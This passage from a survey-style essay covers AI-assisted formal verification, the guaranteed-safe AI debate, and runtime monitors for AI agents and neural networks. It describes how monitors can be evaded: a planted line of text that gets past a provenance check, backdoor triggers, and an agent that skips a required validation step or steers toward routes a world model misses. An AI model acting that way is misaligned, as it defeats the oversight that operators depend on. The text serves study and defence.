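Erdem (2026), in *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant*, went further in a smaller demonstration by supplying no properties. He gave a tool the code of a small program that uses etcd, along with four traces. The tool wrote a specification and an invariant, and TLC found a violation that matched an open bug report, for about 30 cents in total. But Erdem had written the program to trigger that bug, so the traces already contained it, and he acknowledged that a careful person would have noticed it there.

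### Proofs in days and months

The price of proof has fallen at least as much. By October 2026, four AI models had solved every problem in Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of machine-checked mathematical proofs. One of them cost $0.56 per problem. Proofs about software are usually much longer, because they have to deal with every detail of a program.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines. The proof has 1.6 million lines and covers the compiled program running on several processor cores, even when the power fails suddenly. The work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel. It took 102 days, or less than seven person-months if both researchers worked on nothing else, while the first seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. This comparison is rough because the kernels and theorems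 differ. People still planned the proof, and the researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

Consensus protocols, which let a group of servers agree on the order of commands even when some servers fail, are a harder test of design. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) gave an agent notes on 22 papers, reusable code, and a library of proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. The agent designed, programmed and tested a new protocol, and proved a model of it safe, in about 24 hours and for about $199. On workloads of mostly reads, the protocol's average delay was 33% lower than that of the fastest alternative tested.

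It proved linearizability, which means that clients get the same answers as if one machine had carried out their commands one at a time, with each command taking effect after any that finished before it began. The price excludes the researchers' work on the notes, code and proof library. The proof also covers a model of the protocol, not the program, and does not establish liveness.

While building the proof library, the agents found four unreported flaws in two published designs. One was in an optional feature of the Bodega protocol. Suppose every server accepts a write of the value 7, but their replies to the leader are late. Another server may already return 7 to a client, and if a client then asks the leader, the leader answers that no value exists. When a proof gets stuck, these agents can look for a counterexample, which addresses Jackson's 2019 complaint that a failed proof attempt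 doesn't produce one.

The largest effort so far is OSS-Verify, by Anthropic and the company Theorem. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) describes how it reuses fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed random data to a library to try to make it crash. An agent proves that the harness doesn't crash on any input under 64 megabytes. Applied to 123 open-source libraries, the method produced machine-checked proofs and uncovered hundreds of bugs.

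Agents still often fail to verify whole projects. On *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of complete software repositories, GPT-5.5 proved about 87% of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code. But across all the agents tested, only 39 of 172 attempts at this task proved every specification in a repository. Stronger AI models have appeared since, so that share has probably risen.

### Whether cheap proof ends the case for partiality

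Jackson and Wing rejected full verification for ordinary software because it cost too much. If an agent can prove a property for a few hundred dollars, an engineer has less reason to accept a search that covers only small cases. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that at the speed of AI, machine verification is "not only economical but essential to productivity". Agents write code faster than people can read it, and a proof checker can accept a program nobody has read. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a reviewer who reads a 25-line specification instead of the code.

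That reviewer still has to decide whether the 25 lines are the right ones. Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove, and illustrate this with a small library that reads data in pieces. Its fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. A proof that this sequence never crashes is correct, but the library has a bug that appears only on the second read. The library limits each read to the total size of the data instead of the amount left, so with 64 bytes of data, two reads of 40 bytes run 16 bytes past the end.

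Lim and colleagues had agents write broader harnesses for 29 of the libraries, allowing any legal sequence of calls. The original harnesses used 22% of each library's functions on average, and the new ones used 89%. Nobody has yet proved the new harnesses, which are harder to prove because the proof must cover call sequences of any length. A proof would mainly rule out crashes, so a function that returns the wrong answer could still pass. The team left out two encryption libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because of the limits of human review rather than the price of proof. Each has more than 2,000 functions, and people could not properly review a harness that size.

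The new proofs are complete, but their specifications are partial in the same sense. The main xv6 theorem specifies what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands, such as `echo hello world`. It doesn't require anything to appear, and it doesn't rule out one process leaking data to another.

The falling cost of proof therefore weakens the case for partial analysis much more than the case for partial specification. Partial analysis is still useful, though, because proof takes more resources than other checks. Burgelin and colleagues tested candidate protocols first and proved only the final one, to save resources. Formalising and proving it took about 710 million tokens (the units of text that AI models process), ten times as many as the whole search for the design. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a company that wants to verify its entire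 blockchain but started with the parts it considered riskiest. The company reports finding bugs there that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

Agents might eventually remove this bottleneck too by choosing the properties themselves. Specula already does this, but it cited the program's own code and comments as evidence for 87% of its invariants. If programmers misunderstood a requirement and wrote the same mistake into the code, comments and tests, an agent could easily adopt the mistake as an invariant, and a proof would then show that the program does the wrong thing in every case.

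## Whether partial specification suits guaranteed-safe AI: the arguments

AI agents have made proofs much easier to produce, but people still have to decide what to prove. That choice is harder when checking an AI system whose actions affect the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common framework for the task. Jeannette Wing is one of the paper's seventeen authors, as a contributor rather than a lead or core author, and her 2021 research agenda is one of its central examples. Wing also helped make the 1996 case for partial specification, which raises the question of whether that approach would work for AI too.

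### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals that share three components. The world model mathematically describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee.

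Suppose an AI system steers a delivery robot along a hospital corridor. The safety specification is that the robot is never moving when it touches a person. In the world model, the robot travels at up to 2 metres per second and can brake to a halt in one second, covering 1 metre. People walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The AI system proposes to continue at full speed for half a second. In that time, the robot and a person walking towards it could each cover 1 metre. If the robot then brakes, it covers 1 more metre and the person could cover 2 more. The verifier therefore approves the proposal only if everybody is more than 5 metres away, and otherwise the robot brakes.

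This world model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and probably some things that can't. It doesn't predict where anyone will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for over-approximation wherever feasible, and want the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. The model can leave out everything else, such as the colour of the walls.

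They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Judgements by a group of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | A standard set of tests |
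| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Property-based tests |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks representing some human concepts | Automated attacks based on the system's outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Automated attacks that also use its internal states |
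| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures are most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
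| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The levels can differ between components, and even between parts of one world model. For example, engineers could model a robot's sensors more rigorously than the people around it. But Dalrymple and colleagues hold that only verifiers at level 8 or above give strong guarantees. A level 3 specification with a level 9 verifier, which corresponds to a partial specification with a complete analysis, is therefore acceptable. A search of small cases, like Alloy's, has no obvious place on the verifier scale. It covers some possibilities completely but gives no figure for the rest, so it falls short of level 8.

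### The case for starting with partial guarantees

Nobody knows when AI systems will become dangerous enough to need the strongest protections. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend an "anytime" portfolio, in which researchers work on both easier methods such as testing and ambitious ones such as proof, so that the best available protection is ready whenever it is needed. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, defends the same approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing that it deserves serious investment even though it might fail and would not remove every risk from AI.

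Some guarantees would be useful even if the larger programme failed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. These guarantees need only simple specifications. In the paper's self-driving car example, the car follows a full set of rules in the traffic situations its designers have modelled and a smaller set of core safety rules everywhere else.

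Ammann expects each application to be fairly narrow but thinks many of them could protect a large part of society, especially power grids, water supplies and other critical infrastructure. Developers could reuse a world model and specification for later AI systems, which would reduce the work needed for each new guarantee. Outsiders could also read the specification and object to it, which is difficult when the safety rules are implicit in an AI model's training.

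On this view, a guarantee is one layer of protection among several. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, both fail only once in 10,000, so an imperfect safeguard can still be worth having. But this calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and an attacker who can try many plans will keep the one that gets past both.

### Omohundro's case against unproved gaps

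Steve Omohundro, another of the framework's authors, bases his argument on the threat of such attackers. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have very strong reasons to expect safety. They argue that without a proof of safety, malicious AI systems as capable as people will very probably find and exploit vulnerabilities, but that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark made the same point about guardrails, saying that merely trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent opponent.

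Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe, and that AI systems will get better at finding its flaws. Amazon chose proof for its security boundaries for a similar reason. Omohundro thinks critics often misread him as claiming that formal verification makes safety easy.

Omohundro also argued more generally that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that a system really has must have a formal proof. This overstates the theorem, which covers only statements that are true in every interpretation of the chosen axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that, for any consistent axioms, some programs with unlimited memory never reach a bad state, but this can't be proved from those axioms. A machine with finite memory avoids this problem because a proof could go through all its states, but that proof might be far too long to write. Omohundro's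 practical argument, which doesn't need the theorem, is that complex systems are rarely safe by accident, so engineers should design them so that a proof is possible.

In practice, Omohundro accepts narrow specifications as a beginning. He and Tegmark want to secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI. They also list security properties that are much easier to specify than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as the rule that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. But Omohundro rejects both relying on a search that may have missed something and treating a narrow guarantee as if it made the whole system safe.

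Omohundro's list of ways to misuse self-driving cars shows how much a narrow guarantee can omit. Criminals or AI systems might use the cars to deliver explosives, steal parcels, block roads or demand ransoms, and a proof that a car never hits anyone would not prevent any of this. He proposes modeling the software, hardware, road rules and laws together and proving that they meet overall safety criteria, which is a much larger task than proving one property.

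### Whether a world model can be good enough

Two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, doubt that anyone can do that. Ammann quotes and answers Dickson's essay on the limits of formal verification at length. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool that about a million programmers use. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he said he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio, but thinks its supporters claim too much.

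Dickson's main objection is that a proof covers only a simplified description of the world. Engineers used formal verification on the onboard software of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their guarantee covered only errors in the program, not the physical landing or even a defective transistor in the computer. Hatfield-Dodds argued that the three-part framework only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

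Ammann accepts that every world model is imperfect but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. This also answers Dickson's complaint that a proof would need detailed data about the starting state of the world, because a safe upper limit often doesn't require the data that an exact prediction would. In the corridor, the verifier needs data on how far away people are, but not on where they intend to go.

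It is hard to set limits that are wide enough to be true but narrow enough to be useful. A child running at 4 metres per second breaks the assumption about walking speed. If the child is 5.1 metres away and running towards the robot, the verifier approves another half-second at full speed, and the robot is still moving when they collide. Allowing for people moving at any speed would make the world model safe but useless, because the robot could never set off. An unsigned comment under Ammann's essay called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. Another participant called the commenter Zac, so this was probably Hatfield-Dodds.

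Ammann's own example leaves this question open. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but, as Ammann notes, the simplification had no proven limit on its error. The example shows that a simple model can support good performance, but not that the model covers everything that might happen.

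Dalrymple and colleagues make two broader replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% if the error rate is one in a thousand, and about 99.9% if it is one in a million. But someone has to establish the error rate, and in an unfamiliar situation this may be as hard as building the model.

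Their second reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing, since tests also assume that later conditions will resemble those tested. It is less effective against Hatfield-Dodds, because a careful list of threats can make assumptions explicit without a formal model.

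### Short guarantees and backup controllers

Dickson also argued that any guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann replies that a short guarantee can be enough if a simpler backup controller can always take over. The verifier then only has to show that the backup can still bring everything to a safe state after the next action, rather than that the AI system will behave safely forever. The corridor check already works this way, with braking as the backup. Looking half a second ahead is enough, provided that the verifier repeats the check every half-second and the world model is right.

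The framework also calls for monitoring whether events fit the world model. A robot that measures the child's speed can discover that its assumption is false. If the child is 5.1 metres away, the robot stops just before they meet if it brakes at once, but not if it reacts half a second later. Monitoring helps only when the warning comes early enough and the backup doesn't depend on the same false assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching a system off is not always a safe backup, because a self-driving car on a motorway needs a controller that can bring it safely to a stop.

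The same commenter called such monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but the framework's guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and monitoring can test that condition. Still, most people take "guaranteed" to mean more than a conditional guarantee.

Dickson would have found the claims more reasonable if supporters had promised only rough estimates of failure rates. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and guesswork. A verifier might prove, for instance, that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 degrees. This is a real guarantee relative to the model, but its usefulness depends on the harm. A 1% chance is too high for releasing a pathogen, though it may be acceptable for overheating.

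### Specifying harm in DNA synthesis

The two sides disagree most clearly about machines that make DNA to order. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro imagined such machines operating only with a proof of safety, and AI systems for biochemical design producing only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He said that researchers don't know what all human DNA does, and that about 40% of human RNA is unknown. Dickson argued that only a simulation of the whole body could show whether a new virus was dangerous.

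Omohundro answered that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can make nothing else. He said he had never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. This is a much better target for formal verification, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. It is also narrower than the claim about designs that are safe for humans, so Hatfield-Dodds had some reason to read the 2023 paper as he did.

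Ammann proposed a different simplification. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, and confirm that none lets the virus enter. That would require a model of a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. This over-approximation would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, but it is meant to err toward rejection. Ammann concedes that current methods can't do this.

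Each proposal replaces "harmful" with something easier to check, and each leaves a different gap. The list can include a sequence that the board wrongly believes is harmless, and it blocks legitimate research on new sequences until the board approves them. The protein test covers viruses that enter human cells, but not toxins or crop diseases. Either proof can be perfect, so the remaining risk lies in the choice of property. The aircraft in Warsaw had the same problem, because its software followed its specification when it kept reverse thrust off.

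Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that designers can sometimes avoid defining a difficult concept by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. For example, engineers can state formally that a car must keep a minimum distance from other objects, even though nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. A proof that the car keeps this distance then needs an assumption about how well it detects those objects. Even whole-system behaviour is hard to specify for a chatbot that gives advice, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and under what circumstances.

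Dickson also pointed out that, even with a perfect specification, a buyer has no easy way to know whether the DNA machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes or has a hidden modification or manufacturing defect. This is a physical version of the model-code gap. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular device, along with hardware that people can trust not to have been altered. These measures would make tampering harder, but the added hardware would also have to meet a specification.

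### Checking the AI model or checking its actions

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that nobody can usefully verify a large AI model. Even a small one has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Treating the parameters as exact real numbers would simplify the proof, but computers round numbers, which sometimes causes errors, so the proof might not apply to the actual program.

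Omohundro and Ammann largely agree, and neither proposes to prove large AI models safe. Omohundro would instead place a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world. The gatekeeper is a runtime monitor, a small component that checks each proposed action and blocks those that fail. The AI system can run any computation, but it must supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper only has to check that proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can do the checking.

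Tegmark proposes a more ambitious alternative, vericoding, in which people would use a neural network to write ordinary programs with proofs, then run those programs instead of the network. In the results Tegmark reported, vericoding succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. AI systems have become much better at proof since then. But the figures cover only tasks that already have a formal specification, and much of what neural networks do well, such as recognising a face, has none. Hatfield-Dodds expects hand-checkable software to remain worse than machine learning at such tasks, so people would still have to deal with the networks' risks. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of the networks' knowledge as code.

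Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is to proposals for AI systems that only answer questions and don't pursue goals. With a few lines of code, a user can turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out each answer automatically. Omohundro agrees that the conversion is trivial. He also worries that AI models small enough to run on phones may become capable of causing harm, and nobody could put a gatekeeper on every phone. This favours attaching guarantees to dangerous equipment, such as a DNA synthesis machine that makes only permitted sequences, because the protection is the same whichever AI system sends the order.

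### Where the comparison with 1996 breaks down

Lightweight formal methods and guaranteed-safe AI start in much the same place. Jackson and Wing told engineers to specify the riskiest parts and to know what a specification leaves out. Early work on guaranteed-safe AI would do this for logins, chips and DNA machines. Both proposals also accept that a complete description is unattainable.

Lightweight formal methods and guaranteed-safe AI differ in what the analysis has to achieve. A lightweight formal method succeeds when it finds an error, even if it misses ten others. A bounded search checks only some of the situations that can occur, whereas guaranteed-safe AI needs a world model that includes all of them and may include others that can't occur. A situation left out of the search can hide a danger, while an overly broad world model only makes a robot stop unnecessarily. Jackson and Wing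 also made an exception for safety-critical work, which is what guaranteed-safe AI is meant for.

The small scope hypothesis doesn't transfer easily to neural networks either, because it concerns mistakes in things people design. Training produces a network's behaviour without a written design for an engineer to model, and it is unclear what a "small" case would be. In an extreme example mentioned by Dalrymple and colleagues, an attacker hides a trigger in an AI model so that finding it is as hard as breaking a code, and the model behaves normally on every other input. A search of small or typical inputs would be unlikely to find the trigger. The hypothesis may still be useful for checking a gatekeeper, whose design people can write down.

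Another difference is that an AI system may steer towards the cases its designers left out, even without malice. Suppose developers train the robot to deliver as fast as possible, and the verifier lets it travel at full speed whenever its sensors detect nobody within 5 metres. On some routes, shelves hide people from the sensors. The robot can travel faster there, so training favours those routes, and the robot spends more of its time where the world model is wrong. If hidden people affected 1% of journeys when staff chose the routes, that figure is a poor guide to the risk once the robot chooses them.

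Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a safety specification may therefore have to be highly accurate when it applies to a system good at planning. By contrast, a specification that omits the accidental mistakes Jackson and Wing had in mind doesn't make them more frequent.

### Which objections a narrow proof escapes

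A proof that covers every case of a narrow property avoids several of these problems. Take a gatekeeper whose designers have proved that a DNA machine makes only sequences on the permitted list:

| Objection | Bounded search of the gatekeeper | Proof about the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| An untested larger case may fail | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| The 1996 argument excluded safety-critical work | Applies | Doesn't apply, since the property has a full proof |
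| A neural network has no design to model | Doesn't apply, because the gatekeeper has a design | Doesn't apply, for the same reason |
| An AI system may look for the missed case | Applies | Applies only outside the model's assumptions |
| The property may be the wrong one | Applies | Applies |

Omohundro's argument is strongest for the fourth row. However capable it is, an AI system can't find a sequence that breaks the proved rule while the assumptions hold. It can still attack the assumptions, for example by interfering with the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken some formally verified systems this way. It can also persuade a member of the biosafety board to add a dangerous sequence to the list. The proof removes one route to harm but leaves the others open, so it has little value unless they are all harder to use.

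Ammann hopes that many narrow guarantees will add up to broad protection, but Jackson and Wing left unsolved the problem of how to combine partial specifications. Suppose two laboratories have machines that refuse to make a certain virus but may make short, harmless fragments of it. Someone could order half the fragments from each laboratory and join them, even though both machines had met their specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues propose breaking a safety property of the whole system into smaller properties and proving each for one component. That method would expose this gap, but it has to start from a specification of what the whole system must never do.

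## Trials of partial guarantees on AI systems

Several teams have built small monitors of the kind Omohundro proposes, though these enforce much simpler rules than "do no harm". One came from Daniel Jackson, 25 years after he and Wing argued for lightweight formal methods. Other teams have proved narrow properties of neural networks themselves.

### A monitor that checks the controller's evidence

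In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) wanted stronger evidence that self-driving cars are safe than road tests can give. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers, and any change to the code would invalidate the result. They could not prove the whole car safe either, because the car recognises objects with neural networks, and nobody can specify exactly what those networks should do.

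A conventional runtime monitor interprets the sensor data itself, which is hard to do with simple software. In snow, a car's laser scanner picks up reflections from the flakes. If the monitor brakes whenever 10% of the reflections are close, it can miss a motorcycle that accounts for only 5%, and it may stop for heavy snow on an empty road. A monitor that could tell snow from obstacles would need the same kind of complicated software it is supposed to check.

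In Certified Control, the car's main controller does this work, but nobody has to trust it. The controller filters out the snow and sends the monitor a certificate, which contains the proposed action and the laser readings that support it. The scanner signs each reading cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to send but can't invent any. Each one shows that the laser beam met nothing before the point that reflected it. To let the car continue, the monitor makes three checks:

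- **Distance:** every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the points extend across the full width and height of the lane ahead.
- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring points in a row, and between neighbouring rows, stay below fixed limits.

If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and leaves out the branch's readings, the certificate has a gap and fails the density check. If the points in a row are at most 10 centimetres apart, anything 12 centimetres wide that crosses the row must block at least one beam from reaching a point beyond the stopping distance.

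The published proof contains a small error. Jackson and colleagues allow points to lie slightly above or below their row, and claim to exclude any sufficiently wide obstacle taller than the gap between rows plus this deviation. If rows are 20 centimetres apart and the permitted deviation is 5, the upper points could all be 5 centimetres too high and the lower ones 5 centimetres too low. An obstacle 28 centimetres tall would then fit between them, although the claimed limit is 25. Counting the deviation twice corrects the claim. The team had used the solver Z3 to check a lemma about points along a single line, for every number of points from 3 to 99, but extended it to a two-dimensional grid by hand.

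The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the team proved by hand that it carries out the three checks. The part of the controller that filters snow and writes the certificate has 2,162 lines, of which 2,064 belong to general-purpose libraries. Counting the libraries is reasonable because a proof of the controller would have to cover them, but the 98 lines written for the task are only about three times the length of the monitor.

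The team tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor let the car drive through the confetti when the way was clear, and it rejected the certificate when the team made the controller ignore the cables. These tests show that the design can work, but the team did not report how often it fails. The team also built monitors for lane markings but did not verify them. These monitors caught several mistakes in recorded drives by openpilot, an open-source driving system.

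Certified Control combines a partial specification with a complete analysis. If the scanner and monitor work correctly, an accepted certificate guarantees that nothing above a certain width and height is within the stopping distance. A tall, thin pole can still go undetected, and the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock. The certificate also doesn't cover a car that is about to cross the lane. The prototype didn't sign laser readings, although timing tests suggested that signing and checking 100 of them would take only 1.4 milliseconds.

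The design assumes that a controller can provide evidence for its decisions. A car that uses one neural network to turn sensor data directly into steering may be unable to provide any. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledged that a bug in the controller can make the car stop when the road is clear, which is a problem wherever stopping is dangerous.

### Rules for the actions of AI agents

AI agents that run code or send money can have monitors too. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing their rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. This one makes the agent ask the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family:

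```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Other responses stop the agent, carry out an action chosen in advance, or ask the AI model to reconsider.

In one test, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report more than 90%, which matches their data if we exclude two categories in which the agent had not written the dangerous code. They inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless.

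The rules also stopped a robot-controlling agent from completing any of the hazardous tasks in its test, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without them, it had completed up to 79% of the tasks in some categories. However, its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% with the rules. A self-driving system with rules obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it. These are good results, but people had written the rules with the benchmarks' risks in mind, so they are weak evidence of how well the approach handles hazards that nobody has described.

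Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. For the robot, they caught 71% of the hazards, but one rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant. Another made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. When o1 was given examples of sensitive files, its rules often protected only those files.

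AgentSpec guarantees only that the response follows when the trigger occurs and the condition is true. In the money rule, safety depends on `is_to_family_member`, which is ordinary Python code that could be wrong. The specification is partial, as in Jackson's monitor, but here nobody has proved that the check implies anything about the world.

### Rules about whole histories

Some violations involve several actions that look harmless individually. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. The agent estimates how the camera moved and uses the estimate to find moving objects. Its instructions require it to validate the estimate first, but it skips this step. The output has the right format, so an ordinary check accepts it, and the car's planning software could then overlook a pedestrian.

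VIGIL records the agent's tool calls and translates the rules into constraints on their order and on the data that passes between them. Before each new call, Z3 checks whether the call would break a rule, given everything recorded so far. Li and colleagues compared it with other monitors on 152 recorded runs:

| Monitor | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms in 80 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
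| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which lists permitted tool calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Li and colleagues chose and labelled the runs themselves, looking for instructions with an enforceable rule, so the comparison probably favours VIGIL. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL caught 298 of 300 violations and AgentSpec 290.

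The mistakes that Li and colleagues describe arose outside the solver. In one, the agent ran a script that was supposed to make a secure archive. The script left the archive unencrypted and deleted the original file, but VIGIL recorded only that the agent had run it. In another, Claude Opus 4.6, which drafts VIGIL's rules from written instructions, turned a restriction on bulk changes to a calendar into a restriction on all changes, so VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved one appointment. VIGIL's analysis covers the whole recorded history, but its guarantee depends on a complete record and correctly translated rules.

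VIGIL also exposed faults in the instructions given to agents, much as early formal methods exposed faults in requirements. In 216 runs with published instructions, it raised 44 alarms, 34 of them for real violations. One set of instructions from NVIDIA put no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a job to a computing cluster, which could waste a lot of money.

General rules would save people from writing new ones for every application, but they work less well. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data or making a payment. On recorded AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29%). In banking tasks, they flagged 79% of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues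 considered this too many for automatic blocking, but thought the rules could be used to choose runs for a person to review.

Much of the trouble came from the logs, which contained no approvals, so the rules treated every payment as unapproved. More detailed rules can check where information came from, for example whether a payee's details appeared earlier in the run. But an attacker who planted one line of text could evade a simple version of this check in at least 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Requiring the details to come from a particular lookup stopped this attack. The logic was not at fault here either. Three monitoring tools, including one with a formally verified core, gave identical verdicts on another set of attacks.

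Independent comparisons are still scarce. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that teams usually present an enforcement system together with their own benchmark. The blocking checks tested in that study had no significant effect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found only eight that dealt mainly with writing specifications. It describes formal guarantees versus scalability as the field's central unresolved trade-off.

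### Proofs about neural networks

A verifier can prove properties of a neural network itself instead of monitoring its output. A typical property is that an image classifier gives the same answer however an attacker changes the pixels, as long as each change is small. Even a small image allows far too many combinations of changes to test one by one, so verifiers work with ranges of values.

For example, a tiny network might have one input, x, between −1 and 1. One of its neurons outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and another outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the claim is that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each output is at most 1, so the simplest calculation gives a limit of 2, which doesn't prove the claim. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If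 x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim. The leading tools calculate tighter limits and examine many cases at once, but they also rely on splitting, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

An annual competition tests these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The second-place tool, which two researchers had created in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108.

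The same tool had won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The scores don't show how much it has improved, because they depend on the other entrants and the choice of benchmarks. Many of the 2026 questions were also fairly easy, since a deliberately basic tool settled 1,551 of them.

Only 18 questions were about the largest network, which had 138 million parameters. Proofs are difficult even for small image classifiers that developers have trained to be easy to verify. One such network classified 85% of its test images correctly. For 60% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stayed correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 14%. A similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 classified only 58%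 correctly, and the tool could prove that the answer stayed correct under those changes for 35%.

The verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winning tool did so once and the fourth-place tool 94 times. Ladner and colleagues usually didn't know the right answer in advance. They rejected a claimed proof only if another tool found a valid counterexample, so a false proof could go unnoticed. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many of the tools also don't account for the rounding errors that Hatfield-Dodds warned about, which can matter when an output is close to the limit.

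These proofs cover every case of a narrow property, but their value depends on the property. For an image, the guarantee applies only to small changes to that particular picture and doesn't show that the network will recognise a different picture. Proofs for some of the competition's control problems are more useful. These problems have two to six inputs, and the proof covers every state within the stated limits, including the network's effect on a mathematical model of the machine it controls.

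### Assurance for whole systems

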